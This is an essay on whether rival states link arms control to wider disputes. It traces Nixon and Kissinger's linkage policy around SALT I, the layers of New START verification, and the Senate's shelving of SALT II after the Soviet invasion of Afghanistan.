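# Linking arms control to wider disputes or keeping it separate

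## What it means to link arms control to other disputes

Rival states that agree to limit their weapons nearly always have other disputes, and they have sometimes linked arms control to those disputes and sometimes kept it separate. In February 2023 Russia suspended New START, the last treaty limiting Russian and American long-range nuclear weapons, and gave American support for Ukraine as a reason. In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT I, their first agreement to limit such weapons, while American aircraft were bombing North Vietnam, which the Soviet Union was arming.

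Russia's choice in 2023 was a case of linkage, which means making progress or compliance in one area depend on a rival's conduct in another. *The Politics of Linkage* (Stein 1980) defines it in almost the same way. The opposite practice is compartmentalization, or insulation, which means carrying on with arms control whatever happens in other disputes. In a letter of February 1969, two weeks after taking office, President Richard Nixon wrote that the previous administration had wanted to pursue agreements with Moscow and "insulate" them from conflicts elsewhere (Office of the Historian, *Foreign Relations, 1969-1976, Volume I, Foundations of Foreign Policy*). He thought this might well be sound for cultural or scientific exchanges, but not for the largest issues, including strategic weapons.

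Most of the historical record comes from the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia. They signed SALT I in 1972, SALT II in 1979, the INF Treaty on shorter-range missiles in 1987, START I in 1991 and New START in 2010. New START took effect in February 2011 and expired in February 2026. The United States and China have never had a treaty limiting their nuclear arms. They have held talks, which China has broken off more than once over Taiwan, and since 2024 they have also talked about AI.

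### A policy and a fact

Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser and later secretary of state, used the word "linkage" to mean two things, one of which was a policy. In his *Foreword to Soviet-American Relations*, he recalled that the Nixon White House tied progress on each issue, especially those Moscow cared about, to progress on several others and to general restraint abroad. A government can adopt such a policy, soften it or drop it. By Kissinger's account, State Department officials at the time wanted to conduct each negotiation on its own merits instead.

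Linkage policies vary in strictness. When the press reported in early 1969 that Nixon had made political progress a condition of arms talks, he denied it to congressional leaders. He said he wanted movement on both at once, but progress on one was not "a condition" of progress on the other. His letter two weeks earlier had also disclaimed "artificial linkages" between specific elements of different issues. A government can therefore be serious about linkage without saying what it wants in return, which leaves its rival to guess what would satisfy it.

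Kissinger also used "linkage" to mean a fact of politics that exists whether or not a government adopts it as policy. He made this argument to the Senate in July 1979, when President Jimmy Carter wanted its consent to SALT II. He complained that Carter's administration had taken linkage for a personal quirk of its predecessors and had decided to "abolish" it. In a prepared statement printed in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The SALT II Treaty* (1979), he replied that nobody could abolish "the simple reality that the two superpowers impinge on each other".

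The same statement gives an example from Kissinger's own time in office. In January 1976 the two governments were close to a compromise on SALT II, but Kissinger says the talks stalled for two reasons. The arrival in Angola of 25,000 Cuban troops, whom he regarded as Soviet proxies, set off an argument in the United States about Soviet motives. The coming presidential election also led President Gerald Ford to put the agreement off. In this account, the troops slowed the treaty by making it harder to defend at home. Kissinger does not describe Ford as withholding SALT to punish Moscow for Angola.

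Kissinger moved quickly from observing that the issues affect one another to arguing that a government should link them on purpose. The second claim needs its own argument, because a government can expect a war to turn its legislature against a treaty and still try to protect the treaty, roughly as Carter's administration did. The distinction between linkage as a fact and linkage as a policy also matters in explaining why a particular negotiation stopped. A leader who stopped talks as a matter of policy can restart them by changing his mind, but that won't bring back lost votes for a treaty.

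### Threats, offers and trades between weapons

Negative linkage withholds cooperation as a punishment or threat, while positive linkage offers a gain in one area in return for a concession in another. Nixon and Kissinger used both. Kissinger told the Senate that their strategy had combined positive incentives for constructive behavior with firm responses to Soviet adventures.

Trade was the main inducement. *The Detente Dilemma*, Time's extracts from Kissinger's memoirs, describes linkage as insisting on Soviet restraint abroad in return for trade arrangements or technology exchanges. Kissinger's critics then used the same method. Senator Henry Jackson led an effort to tie ordinary American tariff terms for Soviet goods to the Soviet Union's treatment of people who wanted to emigrate. Kissinger thought quiet diplomacy was already working and had raised Jewish emigration from 400 people a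 year in 1968 to 35,000 by 1973. Both men offered trade in return for concessions, but they disagreed about how much to ask for and whether to ask in public.

Whether a state is making an offer or a threat depends on what its rival already has. Tariff terms were an inducement to Moscow when it had yet to receive them, but once a country has such terms, a warning that it may lose them is a threat. Similarly, a state can offer arms control talks to a rival that wants them, and after a few rounds it can threaten to cancel them.

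Negotiators also use the word linkage for bargains that cover two kinds of weapon, rather than tying arms control to other disputes. The SALT I agreements came out of what University of Virginia Press' *Nixon and Arms Control* calls an "offensive-defensive linkage". Washington wanted a single package that would halt the Soviet missile build-up and restrict both sides' anti-missile systems. The SALT II talks linked cruise missiles to a Soviet aircraft, the Backfire. The Soviet side wanted to ban cruise missiles with a range above 600 kilometers, and the American side answered that the Backfire should count as a heavy bomber under the limits. Ford was prepared to limit the range and number of some cruise missiles if Moscow limited the Backfire in a comparable way.

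Trades like these are ordinary arms control, because both weapons affect the same military balance and the negotiators can settle the matter in the text they are drafting. Negotiators working on missile numbers cannot settle a war in Angola or Ukraine. As a rough test, a demand is a bargain within arms control if the negotiators could meet it themselves, and linkage to an outside dispute if somebody else's army or arms sales would have to change first. The test sorts most cases, but some are unclear. An arms sale to a third party, for example, involves weapons, but usually not the ones under discussion.

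### How states check a nuclear limit

What a state can withhold depends partly on verification, meaning how each side checks the other. New START is the best example because it used all the main methods together. The *New START Treaty* allowed each side up to 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers, 1,550 warheads on them, and 800 launchers and bombers in total, deployed or not. Each bomber counted as one warhead however many it could carry, while each missile counted as the number of warheads actually fitted to it.

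The oldest method is for a state to use its own satellites and sensors, which treaties call national technical means and which work without the other side's cooperation. Satellites can count missile silos, submarines and bombers because these are large and hard to hide. Article X of the treaty barred each side from interfering with the other's satellites and sensors and from using concealment that would defeat them, except for normal covers at missile bases.

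Satellites are poor at counting warheads, which sit under a cover at the tip of the missile, so the treaty relied on declarations. Each side gave the other a database of its missiles, launchers and bombers, by number, type and location, and notified the other when the data changed. They sent these messages through Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, offices that the two governments keep for such communications. On-site inspections checked whether the declarations were accurate.

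An on-site inspection is a visit by one side's inspectors to the other's facilities. Under Article XI of New START, inspectors could go to missile, submarine and air bases to confirm how many weapons were there and how many warheads the deployed missiles carried. They could also inspect missiles in storage, weapons that a side claimed to have converted or destroyed, and sites that a side said it no longer used for treaty purposes. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2020), inspections let the parties confirm information shared during data exchanges. That information is hard to trust without visits, and inspectors need it to have figures to compare with what they find.

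SALT I and SALT II had no such visits and relied on national technical means. Neither side needed the other's permission to check compliance, but events in a third country could still take away part of the means of checking. Malcolm Toon, the American ambassador in Moscow, told the Senate committee in 1979 that he had at first withheld judgment on whether the United States could verify SALT II, partly because it had lost facilities in Iran. The revolution there had just closed listening posts that tracked Soviet missile tests. After classified briefings, he was satisfied that the United States would detect any violation large enough to affect the strategic balance.

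### The four layers

A state that "stops arms control" can therefore be withholding talks, ratification, verification or compliance with the limits themselves. These steps differ greatly in seriousness, and a state can take one without the others.

Talks are the easiest to stop, because either government can cancel a meeting or decline to set a date, alone and within a day. In his 1969 letter, Nixon reserved the freedom to delay the opening of talks on strategic weapons beyond what the technical review required, and to keep open, at least in public, the possibility of no talks at all. When talks stop, limits already in force remain, but the other side loses the prospect of an agreement and a source of information. Kissinger recalled holding sessions of "thinking out loud" with the Soviet ambassador so that Soviet leaders could study American thinking before having to respond to a proposal.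 How much the loss matters depends on which side wanted the talks more, and that can change within a year.

Ratification makes a signed treaty legally binding, and it gives legislatures a say. In the United States, the president needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators voting, so a minority can block a treaty. A treaty's supporters can also put off the vote. Delay takes effect immediately because there is no treaty in force to cancel, and it can last for years. For example, *Jimmy Carter and SALT II* (American Diplomacy, 1996) recounts that Carter obtained the SALT II accord in 1979 after much difficulty and then could not secure ratification. Without ratification, the other side has made concessions for a bargain that lacks legal force. A legislature can also link a treaty to other disputes without rejecting it. Kissinger advised the senators to consent to SALT II on several conditions,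 including a formal statement that the absence of political restraint would seriously jeopardize the SALT process.

Either government can stop verification at any time, but some parts are much easier to stop than others. To stop the other side's satellites from observing its missiles, a state has to jam or blind the satellites or build covers over the missiles. Article X required each side only to refrain from doing so. Data and notifications need a little more cooperation, because each side has to send them. Inspections need the most. The treaty gave each side a right to visit, but for each visit the host has to admit the team, let its aircraft land and escort it onto a military base. In practice, then, each inspection needs fresh consent even while the treaty is in force.

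Inspections are the easiest part of a working treaty to use as leverage in another dispute. A refusal is visible and takes effect immediately, and the host can reverse it just as quickly. It adds no warheads to any missile. The host also loses something, because the other side will probably refuse visits in return. The other side loses confidence in the declared numbers gradually, because last month's inspection is still good evidence of what the missiles carry and becomes weak evidence only over several years.

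The most serious thing a government can withhold is compliance with the limits themselves. Each government can decide alone to exceed them, but adding warheads to existing missiles takes time, and building new missiles takes years. The lawful way out of New START was withdrawal, which took effect three months after notice. Article XIV allowed it only if "extraordinary events related to the subject matter of this Treaty" had jeopardized the state's supreme interests. Read strictly, this left little room for withdrawing over an unrelated dispute, but each party judged for itself whether such events had occurred, so the wording was a weak barrier. The article did not provide for suspension, in which a state stops performing its obligations without leaving the treaty.

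If one side abandons arms limits, its rival is no longer protected by a cap on the forces aimed at it, but is also free to build up in reply. The prospect of that buildup gives both governments a reason to keep the limits even when they have stopped all other cooperation. Limits can also outlast the agreement that set them. The SALT I freeze on offensive missiles expired in 1977, and Kissinger noted that later administrations continued to observe it, including presidents who had campaigned against the idea.

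## SALT I and Nixon's linkage policy, 1968 to 1972

Moscow was the first to link strategic arms talks to other disputes. When President Lyndon Johnson pressed for talks in June 1967, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, replied that little could come of them while Vietnam and the Middle East were in turmoil. State Department historians conclude from the documents of those years that Soviet leaders delayed an agreement by linking it to settlements in both places. A year later Kosygin agreed to talks, although neither conflict was over.

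On August 19, 1968, the Soviet leaders invited Johnson to a summit in Leningrad in early October. The next day Kosygin proposed that negotiators meet in Geneva on September 30. Kosygin (1968) also supplied a draft announcement, which covered both long-range missiles and defenses against them. The White House planned to announce the summit on August 21.

### The announcement that Johnson dropped

On the evening of August 20 the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, asked to see Johnson, who agreed quickly because he expected to set the date of the summit. Dobrynin instead told him that Soviet and allied troops were entering Czechoslovakia, where a reforming communist government had relaxed censorship. At about the same time, the Washington Post (1968) reported, Secretary of State Dean Rusk was telling a Democratic Party committee that he expected early and important arms talks. The White House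 shelved the announcement. The United States never formally answered the proposal for September 30, according to the State Department's official series of diplomatic documents, *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1969–1976, Volume XII* (2006).

Johnson wrote in his memoir, quoted in CAFE's *A Shattering Moment*, that he had known drastic action in Czechoslovakia would derail the talks "at least for a time". He tried to keep the delay short. In September he had officials sound out Dobrynin about a summit, and the Soviet government responded well. Charles Bohlen, a senior diplomat, warned that a meeting would look like condoning the invasion and would undercut efforts to strengthen NATO. By mid-November Johnson's national security adviser, Walt Rostow, was nevertheless reporting that Moscow was ready, and the White House had December dates in mind.

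Richard Nixon had won the presidential election by then. He let Moscow know that he seriously objected to a summit before his inauguration, and Henry Kissinger told a Soviet embassy official that it would serve only as propaganda to embarrass the new administration. The Russian historian Pupyshev concludes in *Lyndon B. Johnson's 1968 Failed Visit to the USSR* that the summit would have had every chance of taking place without the Czechoslovak crisis and Nixon's candidacy. The sequence of events gives Nixon a large share of the responsibility, because the invasion stopped the announcement overnight but both governments were willing to meet again within three months.

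The talks opened in Helsinki on November 17, 1969, thirteen and a half months after the date Kosygin had proposed. Both arsenals changed in the meantime. By American defense estimates, the Soviet Union had about 900 launchers for intercontinental missiles in September 1968 and about 1,060 a year later, about the same as the American total of 1,054. The United States was adding warheads instead of launchers. In August 1968, four days before the invasion, it first flight-tested missiles with MIRVs, multiple warheads that could be sent to separate targets, and it kept testing them throughout the delay.

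A ban on MIRVs would have been easier to agree on before tests had proved the design, but it is less clear that starting talks earlier would have produced one. When negotiators took up the subject in 1970, the United States asked for on-site inspections, which Moscow had always refused, and the Soviet Union proposed a ban that would have left it free to test. SALT I did not limit MIRVs.

### What Nixon wanted from Moscow

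When Nixon took office, the Soviet government was saying it was ready to talk, and he saw this as leverage. On January 25, 1969, five days after his inauguration, he told the National Security Council that he needed Soviet help to change Hanoi's policy, through "a sort of carrot and stick approach", and that strategic arms talks were "certainly the carrot".

Nixon explained his reasoning in a letter of February 4 to the secretaries of state and defense. He feared that Moscow would use arms talks as a "safety valve" while remaining intransigent elsewhere, and he pointed out that disarmament talks had followed the Soviet invasion of Hungary within nine months. He therefore wanted the timing of talks on strategic weapons to depend partly on progress in the Middle East and in the Paris negotiations on Vietnam. Kissinger explained the policy more fully to reporters two days later, in a briefing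 that the Office of the Historian reprints. He argued that political disputes, not the balance of arms, had caused nearly all the dangerous crises of the previous twenty years, so arms control pursued separately from those disputes might only make them safer to continue. Nixon told Charles de Gaulle, the French president, that an arms agreement alone would create "a sort of euphoria of peace".

Vietnam mattered most among the disputes Nixon linked to arms control. The Soviet Union supplied about 85 percent of North Vietnam's weapons, and Nixon wanted it to use that leverage to get a settlement. One of his aides, Robert Ellsworth, told the Soviet chargé d'affaires four times over one lunch that the president would end the war one way or another. In the Middle East, Nixon wanted Moscow to restrain Egypt and Syria and bring Egypt to accept terms that Israel could live with. Kissinger advised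 him to deal with the Soviet Union directly, partly because a two-power negotiation would make it easier "to establish the linkage to strategic arms talks".

Nixon wanted calm in Berlin. The West German assembly was due to meet in the city on March 5 to elect a federal president, and Moscow had protested. On February 17, Nixon warned Dobrynin that trouble there would make it harder to win the Senate's consent to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, as the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia had the previous autumn. He was describing linkage as a fact of politics in this case, since he supported the treaty and wanted early ratification.

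The Soviet replies were more accommodating than the policy's assumptions implied. The chargé told Ellsworth that his government had only limited influence over the Arab states and the Vietnamese communists and was very sensitive to any hint of "blackmail", but he thought it would agree to start talks on all these subjects at once. Dobrynin told Nixon much the same, accepting that progress in one area would affect the others and suggesting only that they not begin with the hardest problems.

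This exposed a weakness in the American position, which did not specify how much political progress Nixon wanted. Nixon assured Dobrynin, and congressional leaders two days later, that political progress was not a condition of arms talks. Kissinger had told reporters only that the president wanted "enough movement" to show good faith. Moscow had already offered this if it meant a willingness to discuss Vietnam and the Middle East, but it may not have been able to deliver concessions from Hanoi.

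### How the policy wore down in 1969

Nixon's diplomats doubted that Moscow would make political concessions to start the talks. Llewellyn Thompson, who had just finished his second term as ambassador in Moscow, had lunch with Kissinger on February 7 and urged him not to tie the talks to such concessions, because this might have the opposite effect. He also made the case to Nixon and came away thinking the president was inclined to agree.

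By May there was some evidence for Thompson's view. Dobrynin told him over dinner that the leadership in Moscow had been disturbed by American press speculation that economic pressure was making the Soviets eager for talks. More than a month earlier it had instructed Dobrynin not to raise the subject himself. He said that the delay, together with American claims that the Soviet Union was building for a first strike, had created great suspicion. An ambassador has reasons to say this, and the instruction may itself have been a bargaining tactic, but Moscow had stopped asking for the talks that Washington was withholding.

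The State Department was also moving ahead of the White House. At that dinner Thompson, on instructions, told Dobrynin that Secretary of State William Rogers hoped to discuss a date and place within days. When Kissinger sent Nixon the record, he pointed out that the president had not yet decided how to proceed (State Department, *Establishment of the Kissinger–Dobrynin Channel; Dialogue on the Middle East*, 2006). On May 8 Rogers told Dobrynin that he had early summer in mind. After that, holding out for a concession would have meant publicly overruling the secretary of state.

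Congress added to the pressure to negotiate. Nixon wanted money for Safeguard, a system of interceptor missiles, but many senators thought the United States should try to negotiate limits first. In August 1969 the Senate split 50 to 50 on an amendment against Safeguard, and the vice president's vote saved the program. Some senators were also calling for a halt to MIRV tests. With the Senate so closely divided over new weapons, the administration could hardly refuse to discuss limiting them.

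The allies were more divided. De Gaulle told Nixon in February that he was right to raise Vietnam and the Middle East alongside missiles. But other NATO governments wanted better relations with Moscow and had little to gain from waiting for a settlement in Vietnam. In October Willy Brandt became West German chancellor, planning his own negotiations with the Soviet Union. Kissinger conceded in his memoir *White House Years* (1979) that leaks from the bureaucracy and pressure from Congress and the press had forced the administration to give up using the opening of SALT for leverage.

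The Nixon administration did not give up linkage altogether. By June 11, 1969, the United States had offered to start the arms talks, but *Memorandum of Conversation with Ambassador Dobrynin June 11 1969* (Kissinger, 1969) records a narrower form of linkage. Kissinger told Dobrynin that some progress was possible while the Vietnam War went on, but that a "really massive change" depended on ending it and there was no prospect of a summit without a settlement. Dobrynin complained that the Americans always seemed to link things. Kissinger answered that a student of Marxism must believe in objective factors, and that Hanoi's effort to undermine the president was one.

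Nixon then publicly named July 31 as a target for opening the talks, but Dobrynin did not bring Moscow's acceptance until October 20. At the time, Nixon was also pressuring Moscow with a secret nuclear alert meant to alarm the Soviet leaders about Vietnam, but he agreed to the talks anyway. When the delegations met in Helsinki, Hanoi had not changed its terms and the Middle East had no settlement. Berlin had stayed fairly quiet, though Dobrynin had told Rogers in February that Moscow did not want trouble with the United States there.

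### May 1972

By the spring of 1972 the Soviet Union had a better excuse than the United States to break off SALT. The negotiators had nearly finished, and Nixon was due in Moscow on May 22. On March 30 North Vietnam sent its regular army into the South with Soviet-made tanks and artillery. Nixon responded with heavy bombing, and on April 16 American aircraft attacking Haiphong, the North's main port, hit four Soviet merchant ships.

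Moscow protested but still received Kissinger, who arrived secretly four days later to prepare the summit. Nixon had wanted him to insist on Vietnam before discussing anything else. Kissinger went on to other business, including limits on submarine missiles, without getting what Nixon wanted on the war.

The military position in South Vietnam then got worse, and the city of Quang Tri fell on May 1. On May 2 Kissinger met Hanoi's negotiator, Le Duc Tho, in Paris and made no progress. Over the next few days Nixon considered postponing the summit himself, so that the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, could not humiliate him by cancelling it. Kissinger leaned toward postponing. John Connally, the treasury secretary, argued that Nixon should do what he thought necessary in Vietnam and leave the decision about the summit to Moscow.

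Nixon took Connally's advice. On the evening of May 8 he announced on television that the United States was mining Haiphong and North Vietnam's other ports and would attack the railways that carried supplies. Foreign ships had three daylight periods to leave before the mines became active. Some of those ships were Soviet, so the mining directly obstructed Soviet trade two weeks before Nixon's planned summit with Brezhnev in Moscow. Kissinger recalls that the White House thought Moscow would probably cancel the summit.

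The Soviet Union did not cancel the summit on May 9. On May 10 Dobrynin privately protested attacks on Soviet ships. On May 11 the Soviet government publicly condemned the mining and demanded that it end, but did not mention the summit. The same day Nixon received the Soviet trade minister, Nikolai Patolichev, in the Oval Office. When a reporter asked afterwards whether the summit was still on, Patolichev said he had never had any doubts about it.

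The Politburo, the committee that ran the Soviet Union, argued about whether to go ahead with the summit. Dobrynin wrote in his memoir *In Confidence* (1995) that Marshal Andrei Grechko, the defense minister, and Nikolai Podgorny, the head of state, opposed receiving Nixon, while Kosygin and Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko were in favor and Brezhnev hesitated. By Dobrynin's account, the supporters prevailed because cancelling would have given Hanoi a veto over Soviet relations with the United States. Petro Shelest, the party chief in Ukraine, also objected. He lost that post at about the time the party's Central Committee endorsed the summit on May 19.

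Nixon arrived in Moscow on May 22. Two evenings later, at a country house outside the city, Brezhnev, Kosygin and Podgorny took turns denouncing him over Vietnam for about three hours before dinner. Kissinger and Gromyko resumed the missile negotiations that same night. On May 26 Nixon and Brezhnev signed two agreements. The ABM Treaty, which had no end date, limited each country to two sites with 100 interceptor missiles at each. The Interim Agreement froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years, leaving the Soviet Union with 1,618 on land and the United States with 1,054.

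### Why the Soviet leaders went ahead

Many historians give most weight to West Germany in explaining why Moscow went ahead with the summit. Brandt had signed treaties with the Soviet Union and Poland in 1970 that accepted the borders left by the Second World War, as Moscow had wanted for a generation. The opposition had come within two votes of removing him on April 27, and the treaties came before parliament on May 17. A superpower crisis in the week before would have helped the treaties' opponents. The timing supports this explanation, since the Politburo had to decide about the summit while the German vote was still uncertain. But the explanation seems incomplete, because the treaties had passed five days before Nixon landed and the Soviet leaders still wanted him to come.

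China gave Soviet leaders a more lasting reason to keep the summit. Nixon had visited Beijing in February, and cancelling would have left him on better terms with China than with the Soviet Union. Dobrynin had told Kissinger in June 1969 that China was "not an ally" but "our chief security problem". Border clashes that year had made the problem worse.

Some accounts also cite the Soviet need for grain as a reason for not cancelling the May summit. The winter had damaged Soviet crops, and in July 1972 the two governments agreed on $750 million in credit for purchases of American grain. Grain probably mattered less in May, when the full size of the crop failure was not yet clear, although Soviet leaders hoped for wider trade, which a cancellation would have set back.

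The other common explanation is parity. Soviet leaders had told Nixon in 1969 that they would deal on several fronts at once "on the basis of equality", and the agreements recognized the Soviet Union as a strategic equal. They also limited American missile defenses, in which Moscow feared an American lead. Cancelling the summit would have put these gains at risk and done little for Hanoi, which could still receive Soviet weapons overland through China. Soviet leaders could help Hanoi and sign agreements with Washington in the same month, so keeping arms control separate did them little harm beyond some embarrassment.

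### A commission that outlasted a nuclear alert

The ABM Treaty also set up the Standing Consultative Commission, a joint body in which the two governments could raise doubts about compliance and work out how to carry out the agreements. The commission first met in Geneva in 1973. It met in private, at least twice a year, and neither side could publish its proceedings without the other's consent.

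The commission soon had to work through the 1973 Arab-Israeli war. Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on October 6, and both superpowers began flying arms to their clients. On October 24 Brezhnev warned Nixon that the Soviet Union might send troops to the region alone if the United States would not act jointly. That night the United States raised the alert level of its forces worldwide, including its nuclear forces. Neither government withdrew from the commission or suspended the limits. On July 3, 1974, the two governments signed detailed procedures, negotiated in the commission, for dismantling and replacing older missile launchers.

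Boycotting the commission would probably have applied little pressure. Its work was dull and secret, so a boycott would have sent little public signal, and each government would have lost a way to ask about suspicious construction it had seen by satellite. The alert also lasted only days, and the commission never had to withstand a long war between one superpower and the other's client while a legislature watched its meetings.

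### Whether linkage worked

Kissinger maintained that linkage had worked. In his account, Nixon's openings to Moscow and Beijing gave the Soviet leaders so much to lose that they accepted the mining of Haiphong, and their decision left Hanoi isolated. North Vietnam softened its terms in October 1972 and signed a peace agreement in January 1973. Kissinger also pointed to Berlin. In 1971 he told Dobrynin that SALT and the Berlin negotiations should advance together. In September of that year, the four powers responsible for the city reached an agreement that secured Western access.

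Raymond Garthoff, who served on the American SALT delegation and later wrote *Détente and Confrontation* (1985), was much more skeptical. He thought that Nixon and Kissinger overestimated Moscow's power over Hanoi and that linkage obtained little on the war, its main object. On this reading, the Soviet leaders went ahead in 1972 because they wanted the agreements and the summit for their own reasons. They kept their relations with Washington separate from Vietnam, although Nixon had set out to teach them that the two were linked.

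Both men were describing the same decision, so the summit itself cannot show who was right. Soviet conduct toward Vietnam is a better test, and it mostly supports Garthoff. Moscow kept arming North Vietnam. It also passed messages and urged Hanoi to negotiate, but Hanoi shifted its position only after its offensive had stalled under American bombing. It was Washington that changed its terms. Kissinger had said in 1969 that there could be no summit without a settlement in Vietnam, but Nixon went to Moscow eight months before reaching one.

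Berlin is Kissinger's stronger example of linkage, though Brandt deserves some of the credit. He had said that West Germany would not ratify its treaty with Moscow until there was a satisfactory Berlin agreement. Moscow badly wanted the treaty, and it could deliver on Berlin because its ally East Germany controlled the access routes. The demand was also specific enough that both sides could tell when Moscow had met it. None of these conditions held for the demands over Vietnam in 1969.

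Kissinger is also a problematic witness because he was judging his own policy. According to the State Department's SALT volume, he and Nixon saw the talks as a tool for "policy linkage". Arms Control Wonk's *Nixon, Kissinger, and SALT* (2012), a critical reading of the same documents, describes Nixon as having an uncertain grasp of the issues and not questioning Kissinger's version of events. Kissinger and Dobrynin each wrote records of their talks, which provide a partial check. Their records for June 1969 agree that Vietnam was the White House's main concern. They don't show what the Politburo would have done if Nixon had asked for less or had started SALT on time.

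## The shelving of SALT II after the invasion of Afghanistan

Jimmy Carter became president in January 1977 and made a second strategic arms treaty one of his main aims. He and Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II in Vienna on June 18, 1979. Carter's administration maintained that the treaty deserved support whatever the Soviet Union did elsewhere, but many senators disagreed, and ratification required the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, and the Senate never voted on the treaty.

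### What SALT II limited

SALT I had frozen the two sides' missile launchers at unequal numbers, while SALT II set equal ceilings. According to the Federation of American Scientists, an arms control group founded by nuclear scientists, each side could have 2,400 long-range missile launchers and heavy bombers at first and 2,250 after a reduction in 1981. At most 1,320 of these could be launchers for missiles with MIRVs or bombers with long-range cruise missiles. At most 1,200 could be launchers for missiles with MIRVs, and at most 820 of those could be on land. Each side could also introduce only one new type of land-based long-range missile. The treaty was to run until the end of 1985.

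Under SALT II, only the Soviet Union would have had to cut its forces. The Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks II (SALT II)* puts the cut at roughly 270 launchers and bombers. American forces were already below the ceiling and could have grown.

The treaty relied on national technical means for verification, without inspections, and the negotiators wrote rules that could be checked this way. Satellites cannot show how many warheads a missile carries, so once a side had tested a type of missile with MIRVs, every missile of that type counted as having them. Missiles also radio measurements to their engineers during tests, and the other side can intercept these signals, known as telemetry. The treaty banned encrypting telemetry whenever this would impede verification, which left the two sides room to dispute which signals verification required.

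### The Horn of Africa

The first serious quarrel over the treaty and Soviet conduct abroad concerned Ethiopia. Somalia invaded Ethiopia's Ogaden region in 1977, and the Soviet Union, until then Somalia's patron, sent arms to Ethiopia while Cuba sent troops. According to State Department historians, Carter's two main foreign policy advisers disagreed about how to respond. Cyrus Vance, the secretary of state, thought an arms agreement mattered far more than American frustration over Africa. Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, thought an easy Soviet success in Ethiopia would encourage Moscow to exploit other African conflicts.

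Carter drew on both positions. In his 1978 instructions for talks with Moscow, printed in the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, he wrote that "détente cannot be compartmentalized" and mentioned SALT and Africa together as matters that would shape relations for years. He nevertheless continued the arms negotiations. He also told a news conference, according to the White House transcript, that Soviet involvement in Africa would make a treaty "much more difficult to sell to the American people". Carter was warning Moscow about linkage as a fact of politics, in Kissinger's sense, without adopting it as a policy.

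Senator Bob Dole, a Kansas Republican, supported linkage. In an April 1978 statement held in the Dole Archives, he urged Vance to tell Moscow that there would be no SALT treaty unless Soviet and Cuban forces left Africa. He called Vance's denial of any linkage naive, "at least so far as the Senate is concerned". Dole was predicting how the Senate would act, and as a senator he would have a vote in its decision.

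Brzezinski later wrote that SALT "lies buried in the sands of the Ogaden". He meant that the weak American response there had started a decline in public confidence in détente, and that the treaty eventually lost its support as a result. Negotiators finished the treaty more than a year after the fighting in the Ogaden, so the dispute over it did not stop the talks. His remark better explains the treaty's trouble in the Senate, though several later events did at least as much damage.

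### The Senate in 1979

The treaty's prospects were uncertain from the start. In May 1979, NZPA-Reuter's *Carter has uphill fight ahead over S.A.L.T. II* reported that several leading senators considered the outcome open. Democrats held 58 of the 100 seats, so Carter needed at least nine votes from outside his party even if every Democrat supported him.

At the end of August, Frank Church, the Democratic chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, announced that American intelligence had found a Soviet combat brigade of 2,000 to 3,000 men in Cuba. Church supported SALT II but faced a hard campaign for re-election in conservative Idaho, and he said the Senate would not consent to the treaty while the brigade stayed. Carter called the situation unacceptable. Intelligence officials then worked out that Soviet troops had been there since the early 1960s. Moscow refused to remove them, and Carter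 ended up accepting their presence. On October 1 he announced more surveillance of Cuba and asked the Senate to judge the treaty on its merits. The affair delayed the treaty by about a month.

Church's committee approved the treaty on November 9 by nine votes to six, short of the two-thirds majority the treaty would need on the Senate floor. The Armed Services Committee had no formal power over the treaty, but on December 20 it voted ten to none, with seven members abstaining, to adopt a report that found the treaty contrary to American security interests unless the Senate made major changes.

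Some undecided senators cared less about the treaty's text than about the defense budget. Sam Nunn, a Georgia Democrat respected on military matters, wanted the budget to rise by about 5 percent a year after inflation. On December 12, Carter announced a five-year plan that came close to that. On December 17, he replied to 19 doubtful senators who had written to him about the treaty (Carter 1979). They were 11 Republicans and eight Democrats, including Nunn and John Warner of Virginia. Carter thanked them for commending the defense plan and offered to begin meetings soon. If all 19 had voted no, 15 more opponents would have been enough to defeat the treaty.

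### Whether it could have passed

The invasion of Afghanistan began a week after Carter wrote that letter, so nobody learned whether the meetings would have worked. Charles Mohr reported in the New York Times that administration officials and members of Congress were divided over whether the treaty was already moribund before the invasion (*Arms Pact Outlook Called Dim Anyway*, 1980). Informal polls of uncommitted senators, including one by the Times, had found a serious possibility of defeat even before the crises in Iran and Afghanistan. White House officials told Mohr that the Senate might still consent later in 1980.

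For *Delay on SALT*, Southerland (1980) interviewed arms control specialists for the Christian Science Monitor. They were gloomier, doubting that the Senate would ratify the treaty in 1980, if ever, partly because Republicans would gain little from voting for it in an election year.

Still, some evidence suggests that an undecided senator could be persuaded. Brumage's *Senator Byrd and the SALT II Treaty* describes how Robert Byrd, the Democratic majority leader, told Brezhnev in July 1979 that he had not made up his mind. Byrd later supported the treaty despite letters and petitions against it from his own state. Nunn and his allies had also obtained much of the defense spending they wanted. But Carter's opponents could keep raising their demands, and the election was getting closer. Some analysts blame the administration, arguing that its political mistakes, mostly before the signing, had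 already weakened confidence in its handling of strategic issues.

On this evidence, the treaty was probably a few votes short in mid-December 1979 and had a small chance of passing in the spring. The invasion removed that chance and explains why Carter set the treaty aside when he did, but it is probably not the only reason the treaty failed.

### What Carter asked for

Carter and his advisers discussed SALT II on January 2, 1980. According to the minutes in the National Security Council's *SCC Meeting on Soviet Forces in Afghanistan* (1980), Byrd had told Carter that he wanted to keep the treaty on the Senate's calendar without bringing it to the floor. Lloyd Cutler, the White House counsel, saw no sense in withdrawing a treaty that served American security, but said they could not get the votes while the hostage crisis in Iran and the situation in Afghanistan remained unresolved. He suggested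 they might have to consider withdrawing it if Moscow vetoed United Nations sanctions on Iran. Moscow did so on January 13, but Carter still did not withdraw the treaty.

Harold Brown, the defense secretary, distinguished SALT from the talks on limiting naval forces in the Indian Ocean. He thought the invasion had removed the basis for the Indian Ocean talks, which were meant to reduce great-power rivalry in a region that Soviet troops had just moved toward. SALT was meant to lessen the danger of nuclear war and avoid a nuclear arms race, and Brown thought avoiding that race was particularly useful when the United States wanted to spend more on conventional forces. Brzezinski, who had argued for a tougher response in Ethiopia, now favored leaving arms control out of the retaliation. Warren Christopher, Vance's deputy, reported that the European allies valued SALT highly.

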